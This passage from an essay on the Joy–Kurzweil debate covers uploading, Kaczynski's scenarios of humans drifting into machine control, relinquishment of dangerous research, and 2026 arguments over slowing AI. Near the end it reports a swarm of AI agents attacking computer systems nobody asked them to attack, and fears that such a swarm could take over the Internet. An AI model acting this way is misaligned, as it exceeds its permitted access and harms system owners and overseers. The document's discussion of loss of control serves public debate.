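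Kurzweil replied with a slippery slope argument in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. Computers could already emulate a neuron, or even a large cluster of neurons, in great detail, he wrote, and he challenged his critics to say where emulation would have to stop. Responding to an earlier version of the argument based on cochlear implants, Searle had agreed that artificial hardware might be conscious if it duplicated the brain's power to cause consciousness. But if consciousness depends on what the hardware does, Kurzweil cannot also claim that people will be "software, not hardware".

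Searle was right that a cochlear implant does more than simulate, since it sends electrical currents into a nerve. But a program in the implant determines which currents to send. A brain built entirely from such parts would both run programs and have physical effects, and Searle offered no test for whether those effects were the ones consciousness requires. If they were not, a patient could gradually lose consciousness while the replacement parts kept producing reports that all was well. Searle's view is therefore much more alarming than it sounded in the hotel bar, because if he is right and people believe Kurzweil, a whole society could upload itself and die without anyone noticing.

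Joy's objection holds even if Searle is wrong. He asked whether people who moved into their technology would "thereafter be ourselves or even human", and he expected robotic life to be unlike human life in any sense we understand. An upload might be conscious, and even be the same person, but have no single body, never grow old and need no one's care. Joy did not say which of these losses would matter most, so his objection provides no way to distinguish a harmless implant from a first step toward no longer being human.

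Hillis was addressing this scenario when he answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. His answer works better here than it does against Kaczynski, because gradual change may be what keeps a person the same person. Gregory Stock, who directed a program on medicine and technology at UCLA, went further in one of the letters about Joy's essay that Wired printed in *Rants & Raves*. He told Joy that his grandchildren, "whoever or whatever they are", would probably think the future was just fine. They might, but the technology would already have changed them, so their approval would not give people in 2000 a reason to want that future. Vinge had already wondered what a mind that grew forever would still share with the person it started as.

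### How people could lose control without a fight

Theodore Kaczynski, whose argument had first disturbed Joy, was a former mathematics professor at Berkeley. His bombs killed three people and wounded 23, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*. He got newspapers to publish the manifesto containing the argument by threatening to kill more people. Like Joy, Kurzweil condemned him, writing in his book that he was glad Kaczynski was behind bars and that his tactics deserved punishment. Both men still examined his reasoning, whose merit does not depend on his crimes.

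The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. In one scenario, people delegate one decision after another to the machines because the machines get better results. Eventually, the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any person to make. Switching the machines off "would amount to suicide", so people have to accept whatever the machines decide, even though nobody handed over power and no machine seized it.

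In Kaczynski's other scenario, people keep control of the machines, but only a tiny elite controls the large systems. It can manage the masses better than any earlier elite could, and it no longer needs them to work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A humane one might use propaganda or biology to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A soft-hearted one would keep everyone fed, healthy and busy with a wholesome hobby, and would give "treatment" to anyone dissatisfied. These people might be happy, but Kaczynski thought they would have the status of domestic animals.

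The argument about dependence doesn't show that people who need machines must obey them. Most people would also die without farming or electricity, but neither makes decisions for them. Machines can make decisions, but people who disliked one machine's decisions could switch to another without turning them all off. Switching would not help if the machines shared the same faults, or if people could no longer tell good decisions from bad ones. The second problem is quite likely, given the complexity Kaczynski describes.

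Kaczynski's argument about the elite assumes that rulers tolerate everyone else because they need their work. Many children and retired people do no paid work, but they are protected by their families and the law, and the retired can also vote. The danger he describes is real to the extent that these protections depend on other people's power to strike, fight or refuse to pay taxes, because that power would weaken once machines did the work.

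Kurzweil thought superintelligent machines would seem like "transcendent servants" to people who chose not to merge with them. Daily life with such servants might look the same as life under Kaczynski's soft-hearted elite. The important difference is whether people could dismiss the servants, and by Kurzweil's own forecast, people would barely be able to follow a conversation among the machines.

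### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have begun to argue in public about the choice that Kaczynski described. Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought people would, and in many cases should, hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued for keeping people in charge. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Wang warned against a "handover" of society and Altman against a loss of "agency and control".

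Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), in Newsweek, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also accused his rivals of relying on slogans, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him about democratic control. Amodei did not address his earlier remarks about letting AI make life-critical decisions.

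Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei opposed letting AI govern but thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He added that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, and to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems on its own.

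This distinction rules out a deliberate transfer of power, which Kaczynski had set aside as unlikely. It does much less to rule out drift, because in his account people lose control by delegating tasks, each for a good reason. Software is the clearest current example. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September, and that this speeds up work on the next model. Anthropic's engineers could presumably go back to writing the code themselves, so they have not reached the point where switching the machines off would be suicide. But their competitors would overtake them, which a company can find nearly as hard to accept.

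The evidence of 2026 therefore supports the first half of Kaczynski's argument, that people delegate decisions because machines get better results, but it does not show that people can no longer reclaim those decisions. His account of the elite also looks relevant, since a handful of executives were publicly disputing what humanity should hand over. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes addresses that worry in principle, provided voters and legislators understand the systems well enough to overrule the companies.

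### Robots as competitors

Moravec expected robots to displace people through ordinary business. In a passage Joy quoted from *Robot*, he compared people to the marsupials of South America, which lived apart from the placental mammals of the north until the Isthmus of Panama joined the continents. The northern animals had slightly more effective metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing, and Moravec wrote that they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life.

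Low wages alone would not produce this result. If a robot can do a day's work for a dollar, no employer will pay a person more than that for the same work, but people could live on a dollar a day if food and housing became cheap enough. In Moravec's account, both become more expensive because robot industries compete for the same land and energy. People who own land or shares could live on the income, and Moravec thought that governments could tax the robots and support everyone else "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Both protections depend on people still controlling the law. If people had already drifted into dependence on machines, as Kaczynski described, they might be unable to collect the tax.

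The fossil record fits the comparison less well than Moravec suggested. Many of South America's large pouched predators seem to have died out before their northern counterparts arrived, and opossums survived and spread north. Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, made a broader objection at a Stanford conference in April 2000, where Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec also spoke. In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, from The Technium, he argued that new species rarely replace old ones, because it is easier to find a new niche than to take over an occupied one. Most extinctions have other causes, such as comets and changes in climate. Human beings are one large exception to his rule. They have wiped out many species by hunting them and taking their land, and they are the closest example so far of a newcomer with superior intelligence.

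Moravec told the same conference how the competitors would develop. In the talk, which organism.earth has transcribed, he rated the robots of the day as about equal to a guppy. The first mass-market robot would be a vacuum cleaner that mapped the house by itself. General-purpose robots with the abilities of a lizard would follow, perhaps as soon as 2010, and robots that could learn like a mouse would arrive about ten years after that. Later generations would first become able to imagine their actions before taking them, and then to reason abstractly. He wanted robots to keep track of how people felt so that they would avoid doing anything people disliked. That design might make a robot considerate to the people it served, but it would not stop its owner's company from outbidding people for land.

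None of this alarmed Moravec. In 1986 he had written of the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake people in every area, and had offered mind transfer as the way to keep up. At Stanford he quoted the space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who said that Earth is humanity's cradle but that people cannot live in a cradle forever. Moravec thought of robots as humanity's children. Kelly liked the idea and added that parents have to let their children go, after teaching them good values. Joy had already rejected the comparison, saying that the robots "would in no sense be our children". It also leaves out the part of Moravec's forecast that Joy found most disturbing, that robots would price people out of food.

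### The same events, different verdicts

The historian George Dyson thought Joy had chosen the wrong title. In his letter to Wired, he denied that machines were replacing people and wrote that "we are being incorporated into a machine". He suspected that this machine was too big, too different and perhaps too intelligent for people to understand. He had made the case in *Darwin Among the Machines*, which Joy quotes. As Salon (1997) summarizes it, pieces of software copy themselves across the Internet as DNA copies itself in cells, useful pieces survive, and an unplanned intelligence may emerge from the whole.

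Dyson told Joy that the future would need people more than ever, but people could be needed the way a body needs its cells, without having any say in what happens. Dyson also believed that many of the things "the Kaczynskis are afraid of" had already happened. Another reader, Amy Larkin, gave the example of the automobile, writing that people had already surrendered their air, land and water to it. Cars make no decisions, but they have changed where people live and work so much that many could hardly manage without them.

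Dyson disagreed with the others about what would happen. Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy could have agreed on every event and still disagreed about whether humanity had survived. Suppose the forecasts for 2099 come true exactly, so that most minds run as software and only a few people still think with neurons. Kurzweil would say that humanity had flourished, because the new intelligence was "of human origin" and many of its members had once been people. Moravec would say that humanity had left the world to its descendants. Joy would say that the human species was close to extinction. If Searle was right about consciousness, most of the supposed minds would not be minds at all.

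This disagreement is about what has to continue for humanity to count as surviving, so better forecasts cannot settle it. Kelly expected that we would "redefine ourselves" rather than disappear, and he predicted a century-long identity crisis over what a human being is. Joy could answer that redefining "human" would not save what the word used to describe.

### Was immortality the right goal?

Joy also objected to Kurzweil's goal. He cited *Fraternités*, a book by the French writer Jacques Attali that describes four utopias people have pursued in turn. The earliest societies hoped for *Eternity* with the gods after death. The Hebrews and Greeks began to dream of a city of *Liberty*. Others saw that in a market society some people's liberty came at the expense of others, and they sought *Equality*. Attali's fourth utopia is *Fraternity*, in which each person's happiness depends on the happiness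 of others.

Joy wrote that this "crystallized" his problem with Kurzweil's dream. He saw near-immortality through robotics as a technological version of Eternity, and thought it might not be the most desirable utopia even if it worked. He drew on the Dalai Lama, who argued that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. The Dalai Lama urged people to live with compassion and a sense of universal responsibility.

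Kurzweil wanted more than a long life. He believed that the purpose of life is to evolve towards greater intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, and he called the escape from biological limits "an essential spiritual quest". Natural selection has no such purpose, so he was stating his own values. Given those values, he would not have accepted Joy's description of his goal as mere Eternity. Samantha Atkins, a software architect who wrote to Wired, defended the same hope for everyone, saying that humanity had a long-term future only if it transformed itself.

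Long life and fraternity can be compatible, as when a doctor cures a disease. Joy's objection is strongest where they conflict, when one person's pursuit of immortality puts everyone else at risk. Someone who expects to die within a few decades may gladly accept better than even odds of surviving the century, because the alternative is death. But humanity as a whole can continue through its children without taking that gamble. Joy therefore asked people not to pursue near-immortality without considering "the commensurate increase in the risk of extinction", which would fall on people who had never wanted to live forever.

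## Should dangerous research be given up?

Joy thought that scientists and companies should stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge and let inspectors check that they had stopped. Kurzweil thought they should give up only particular dangerous designs. In 2005 the two men objected together when the US government published the genome of a deadly virus. Their critics doubted that anyone could enforce a ban.

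### What Joy proposed

Joy never said which kinds of knowledge he wanted to limit, and his essay only hints at how far he would go. He wrote about verifying the relinquishment of "certain GNR technologies", which implies that work on others could continue. He also thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care.

Joy was more specific about enforcement. Inspectors would check compliance much as they would under a treaty on biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", in cyberspace as well as in laboratories. Companies would have to show them proprietary research. Joy expected strong resistance to this loss of privacy. He suggested giving companies new legal protection for their inventions, so that they could show inspectors their work without losing it to competitors. He did not say who would employ the inspectors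 or what would happen to anyone they caught.

Joy also proposed that scientists and engineers adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations, "even at high personal cost". He presented this as an answer to Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb. Fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Joy, who was trying to make software more reliable, wrote that he would be morally obligated to stop if he came to believe that this work made the world more dangerous.

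Joy wanted scientists to decide early because of what had happened in the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Its physicists had feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them felt the work should perhaps stop. Their director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued for continuing so that the future United Nations would know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy found this reason strange and suspected that the project had too much momentum to stop, with the first test about two months away. He quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said the United States dropped the bomb because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

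The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb. His refusal made little difference, because his colleagues carried on without him. An oath to refuse dangerous work could slow a project only if many people with scarce skills kept it. Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash Conferences on arms control, whose work Joy wanted to extend to the new technologies.

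### The arms-control precedents

Joy's earliest precedent was a failed plan to control nuclear weapons. In 1946 Oppenheimer and others drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed that an international agency own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that could make material for bombs. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June and added punishments that no country could veto. The United States wanted controls in place before it destroyed its bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Joy cited the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that Baruch's additions had doomed the plan but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

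Joy's "shining example" was the American decision to give up biological weapons. President Nixon announced it in November 1969, without waiting for any other country to do the same, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. In Joy's account, the government realized that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy afterwards, so American research would end up arming terrorists and hostile states, and the country would be safer without them. But the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it gave up little military power, and no company lost a market.

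The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned this decision into a treaty. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. The treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

Much of the Soviet work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like a civilian drug company. Together with its military counterparts, it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the program but had little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992.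 Joy, writing eight years later, left it out of his account. His source for the precedent is a talk by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the American government to renounce biological weapons and later led the team that traced the Sverdlovsk deaths to the plant.

The Soviet program supports Joy's demand for inspection, because it shows that a promise without inspection can't be relied on. But if a program of that size could stay hidden for more than fifteen years, inspectors would have much less chance of finding the small groups he feared. Governments were still negotiating to add inspections to the treaty when Joy wrote that they had "already done a lot of relevant work". In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would expose biotechnology companies' secrets, a conflict Joy had hoped to solve, and would not catch determined cheats.

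The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has done better. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories as well as military sites, under rules that protect trade secrets. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The treaty has not stopped every violation, since Syria used nerve gas again after joining in 2013, but it shows that a profitable industry can accept inspection. Chemical weapons are easier to police than diseases, because an army needs tonnes of them, while a sample of a virus can multiply.

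These treaties forbid weapons and the work of making them, but none of them limited knowledge. Biologists may still study anthrax, and chemists may still learn how nerve gas works. Joy proposed to stop some of the research that comes before weapons are made, so his precedents support a narrower policy than the one he recommended.

Biology offers a closer precedent, which Joy does not mention. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. This worked without a treaty, but the pause lasted only months, covered a short list of experiments and involved a small number of laboratories that mostly depended on public money.

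### Would a ban work, and what would it cost?

Vinge had already argued that competition would defeat any ban. Kurzweil added that abandoning a whole field would push it underground, where "less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would be the only people with the expertise. He thought a ban on nanotechnology was especially hopeless because the field was the result of many separate projects to make things smaller, so there was no central program to shut down.

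Kurzweil expected development underground to continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", but secrecy would hinder it. Under his own law of accelerating returns, a technology speeds up because people invest in it and build on one another's results. A hidden laboratory has few investors, cannot publish and has trouble buying equipment. The Soviet Union could make up for this with a state budget, which a terrorist group lacks. A ban might therefore slow the most dangerous people considerably. It would also slow the people working on defenses, who would be easier to find and more likely to obey.

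Kurzweil's second objection was that giving up dangerous research would also mean giving up cures. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that society was canceling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same methods. Joy had not called for canceling them all, and he acknowledged that genetic engineering might cure most diseases. But he didn't explain how society could give up the dangerous knowledge and keep the treatments.

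Kurzweil cited Kaczynski, who had called modern technology "a unified system" and argued that nobody could remove only the bad parts. Kaczynski's example was medicine, which depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computing, and on a society rich enough to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil agreed that technologies depend on one another in this way. Kaczynski had concluded that people should give up all modern technology, but Kurzweil thought the same fact was a reason to reject bans on whole fields.

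This argument also threatens Kurzweil's own proposal. If nobody can separate the good parts of technology from the bad, researchers cannot give up only the dangerous designs. He can answer that fields depend on one another but individual products do not. Medicine, for instance, needs chemistry but not nerve gas. This answer is plausible for machines but much less so for knowledge about diseases, since knowing what makes a virus deadly is useful for making both vaccines and weapons.

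The philosopher Max More made a harsher case in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He had helped found the institute to promote human enhancement through technology. He put the chances of a worldwide ban at "practically zero", because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered both wealth and military power. He pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He argued that a partial ban would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to develop these technologies faster instead.

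Nixon's decision is Joy's best answer to this. Stopping can make you safer even if your rivals continue, provided the main danger is that others will copy your work, but it does not help when the danger is that a rival will get ahead on its own. More's argument is therefore strongest for technologies that give a lasting advantage to whoever leads, and weakest for designs that anyone can copy once they exist. Engineered diseases belong to the second group, but More leaves them out of his essay, calling genetic engineering "an insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI.

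More also found relinquishment "ethically appalling", because people were dying while they waited for the treatments it would delay. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". His objection has real weight, since a little over 50 million people died each year around 2000. But about six billion people were alive, so reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save roughly 60 million lives on average. Even if the new technologies could abolish death entirely, that reduction would be worth a delay of about a year, or longer if future generations count. This supports Joy only if a ban would reduce the risk, which More denied. More also said that he would favor the free search for knowledge even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, but people who do not share that preference would bear the risk too.

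Gregory Stock, a UCLA program director, doubted that people would give up advanced technology "without some prior disaster". In his letter to Wired, he wrote that seriously delaying it would require "an intrusive totalitarian solution globally". Peter Trei, a software engineer at a security company, feared that politicians who wanted to restrict privacy would seize on Joy's article. Joy had acknowledged that inspection conflicted with privacy but had not resolved the conflict.

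The policing a ban needs depends on what it covers. The chemical weapons treaty has not required a police state, because inspectors can concentrate on certain chemicals and the factories that handle them. A ban on knowledge that fits on a disk would need more policing. Stock's objection is therefore very strong against a ban that has to stop every individual, but weaker against a ban on work that passes through a few suppliers.

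Michael Dertouzos objected that people cannot judge a technology in advance. Kurzweil, in his exchange with Dertouzos, called this irrelevant. He wrote that people don't need to foresee all the uses of biotechnology to see the danger if every college laboratory can make a new pathogen. Poor foresight is also no reason for confidence that a technology is safe. Dertouzos proposed judging with feelings and faith as well as reason, which is closer to Joy's method than he seems to have noticed. Joy appealed to common sense and praised his grandmother, a nurse who had opposed the overuse of antibiotics because it seemed wrong to her.

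### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil thought that "relinquishment at the right level" was part of a responsible answer. He supported fine-grained relinquishment and said that Joy wanted to give up entire fields, such as nanotechnology. He saw this "granularity" as the point on which they disagreed, though part of the disagreement may have been about a position Joy did not hold.

Kurzweil's main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organization, that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. In its full guidelines, published in 2000, the institute also discouraged designs that could evolve. It recommended that any machine able to copy itself should depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, so that a machine that escaped would soon run out and stop. The guidelines were voluntary, and as More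 observed, less cautious developers would refuse to follow them.

A second example came from the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. Ordinary living things carry their own instructions, so every bacterium that escapes takes along everything it needs to make more. Merkle's *Broadcast Architecture* separates the machine from its instructions:

1. A central computer stores the complete instructions for building a product or another assembler.
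2. The computer sends out one instruction at a time to a large number of assemblers, for example as pressure waves in the fluid around them.
3. Each assembler carries out the instruction it has just received. It has no memory that could hold the whole set.
4. The assemblers repeat this until they have finished the product or the copy.
5. When the computer stops sending, all copying stops.

Kurzweil described the central computer as a secure server that would not send codes for undesirable copying, and he suggested banning any physical replicator that carried its own codes. An assembler that drifted out of the factory would then be harmless, so this is a good safeguard against the laboratory accident that Joy feared.

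The broadcast architecture is a much weaker safeguard against sabotage. An attacker who broke into the server could send new instructions to every machine in range, and an attacker with a transmitter would not need the server. Someone could also add a memory to one assembler to record the broadcast, so that it and its copies would carry their own instructions. Encryption would make the first two attacks harder, but it would not stop an engineer from building an independent replicator from the start. Kurzweil's ban would have to rely on inspectors or police to find that person.

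Kurzweil admitted that the Broadcast Architecture is impossible in biology, because cells carry their own DNA. So it offers no protection against engineered diseases, which he expected to arrive well before nanotechnological replicators. He hoped that engineers would eventually replace the DNA in living cells with nanotechnology that took its codes from a server. He did not discuss the power this would give whoever ran the server over the life of everyone with such cells, or the risk that a long server failure could be fatal.

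Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defenses and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He noted that intelligence agencies were already using software to pick out words in telephone calls, and that people were arguing over the FBI's email-monitoring system, Carnivore, and over proposals to give the authorities a way around encryption. Joy's essay gives one reason to rely heavily on regulation, citing David Forrest's argument that courts could not deter a nanotechnology company by making it pay for harm, because no company could pay for the destruction of the biosphere.

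Kurzweil's plan therefore needs surveillance too, and in one respect it is harder to enforce than a broad ban. Joy observed that verification becomes more difficult as it becomes harder to distinguish "relinquished from legitimate activities". If a country bans all nanotechnology, an inspector who finds a nanotechnology laboratory has found a violation, but if it bans only certain replicators, the inspector has to understand what the laboratory is building. Cheats can also hide among the many people doing permitted work. However, fewer people will accept a broad ban, because it would stop more useful research.

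### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy had a real case of dangerous research to consider. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention announced that they had rebuilt the influenza virus that killed perhaps 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Another team published the last three of the virus's eight gene segments, and the full sequence became available in GenBank, a public database.

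Kurzweil and Joy responded on October 17 with a New York Times op-ed, "Recipe for Destruction". They described the genome as essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction and called its publication "extremely foolish". They thought this was worse than publishing the plans of an atomic bomb, because the virus could kill more people and would be easier to make from its sequence than a bomb, which requires plutonium or enriched uranium. They called for international agreements among scientific organizations to limit such publications, and for a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop defenses against new viruses.

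A federal advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the two papers before they appeared and unanimously supported publication because its members thought the benefits to public health outweighed the risk. Researchers needed the sequence to learn what had made the virus so deadly, to recognize similar changes in the bird flu then spreading in Asia, and to test drugs and vaccines. Existing antiviral drugs worked against the rebuilt virus, and most people probably had some immunity from related strains. Five of the virus's eight gene segments had already been public for one to six years, so withholding the papers would have kept only the other three secret.

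Later research gave the scientists some support. In 2010 a team reported that the vaccine against the 2009 pandemic strain protected mice from the 1918 virus, which suggests that a release would now do less harm than the op-ed warned. Nobody is known to have used the sequence as a weapon in the twenty-one years since it was published, but that is weak evidence of safety, because a single attack could be disastrous. The op-ed was right that publication cannot be undone, and making a virus keeps getting cheaper and requires less and less skill. Instead of publishing the full sequence, scientists could have shared the last segments only with approved laboratories, which would have kept many of the benefits.

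The two men's positions on this question had almost merged. Both wanted to restrict a single genetic sequence, which fit Kurzweil's policy of giving up specific things and, because the sequence was pure information, Joy's policy of limiting knowledge. Joy had also joined a call for a crash program to build defenses, though he had written in 2000 that nobody could build shields against genetic engineering in time.

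### Mirror life and mail-order DNA

The clearest recent attempt at relinquishment concerns *mirror bacteria*, which do not exist. Many molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA and RNA use right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium and that the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it. If it found enough food that has no handedness, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

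The authors thought that building a mirror cell would take at least a decade. They recommended that scientists not try and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless new evidence showed it to be safe. Some of the authors had been working towards mirror cells themselves, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave the project up. They wanted research to continue on individual mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly and which may make good drugs.

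Not making mirror cells is fine-grained relinquishment almost exactly as Kurzweil described it, since it gives up one design and keeps the field around it. It also meets Joy's demand that scientists decide before the dangerous thing exists. It requires little sacrifice, because nobody has a product to lose. But like any narrow ban, it permits work that leads towards the forbidden result. Scientists discussed the question at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, where one difficulty was whether to draw the line earlier, for example at a mirror version of the ribosome, which builds proteins. A mirror ribosome would be very useful for making drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

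Neither Joy nor Kurzweil was among the 38 authors, but Joy's essay has reached people who now discuss such risks. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, quoted Joy's warning about the empowerment of individuals and discussed mirror life as a danger that powerful AI might bring closer. He described humanity's encounter with AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", an image he took from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. Joy had also quoted Sagan, on civilizations that survive their most dangerous period because they "place limits on what may and what must not be done", but unlike Amodei he did not treat the passage itself as inevitable.

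Another approach is to leave research alone and control synthetic DNA. Biologists can order DNA from companies that build it to a given sequence. George Dyson pointed out in his letter to Wired that people could already order it over the phone for a dollar a base, and he expected that a few credit cards might soon be enough to create a designer organism. Companies can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. This resembles the Broadcast Architecture, because the customer cannot build an organism without DNA from a supplier that may refuse the order.

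A buyer can get around the check by finding one careless supplier. MIT researchers tested it, with the FBI's knowledge, by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They reported in 2024 that 36 had sent them. Many companies screen orders voluntarily. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered in May 2025 that this policy be replaced within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement.

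In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, the team helped the suppliers repair the software. It withheld the most sensitive details from the paper and gave them to an organization that releases them only to approved researchers. Twenty years earlier, Kurzweil and Joy had wanted scientists to treat the influenza genome with similar care.

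### Calls to stop or slow AI

Kurzweil's position on AI has changed little since his reply to Joy. In March 2023 an open letter called for laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. Kurzweil did not sign, and publicly explained why. He thought the criterion was too vague, and that anyone who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that did not. He also pointed to the benefits of AI in medicine and other fields, and wanted to deal with the dangers in a "more tailored way". The laboratories did not pause. Joy made no comparably prominent statement.

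In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organized the 2023 letter, made a broader demand. It published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and control it, and strong public support for doing so. The signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak. The ban would allow other AI research to continue, so it is narrower than a ban on the whole field. But nobody knows exactly which improvement would make a system superintelligent, so researchers would find the ban hard to obey.

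In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, did roughly what Joy's oath would have required. He resigned publicly and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026). Unlike Rotblat's departure in 1944, which had changed nothing, Coxon's helped to start a public argument, and Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

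Four days later Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the Internet. His plan has three steps:

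1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators can check safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with attention to how each side would verify it.

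The first step is close to Joy's proposal for opening proprietary work to inspectors, and Anthropic committed to it at once. The plan as a whole is not relinquishment, because Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Joy would have seen a risk in that reasoning, because a project may be as hard to stop as the Manhattan Project by the time researchers understand the danger. The scientists who warned about mirror life acted at a much earlier stage, but they could predict the danger from known biology.

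Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also praised the essay. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw the essay as a plan to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A company can stop serving a model that it keeps on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that people have downloaded. Keeping models on company computers is therefore safer, but it also gives a few companies more control. The same would be true of the server in the Broadcast Architecture. President Trump was unsympathetic for another reason. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns.

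At the end of November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and would set speed limits on AI that improves itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", citing its benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Kurzweil and More had made the same two arguments against Joy.

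Anthropic has itself postponed the main training of its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, a delay that may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A company that used three new models a year this way would lose six weeks in total, which is small compared with the acceleration the delay is meant to control. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

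That finding came from METR, an independent evaluator that Anthropic had given access to internal data. Joy wanted outsiders to be able to make and publish this kind of finding.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a position much closer to Joy's. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country could not be enough. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

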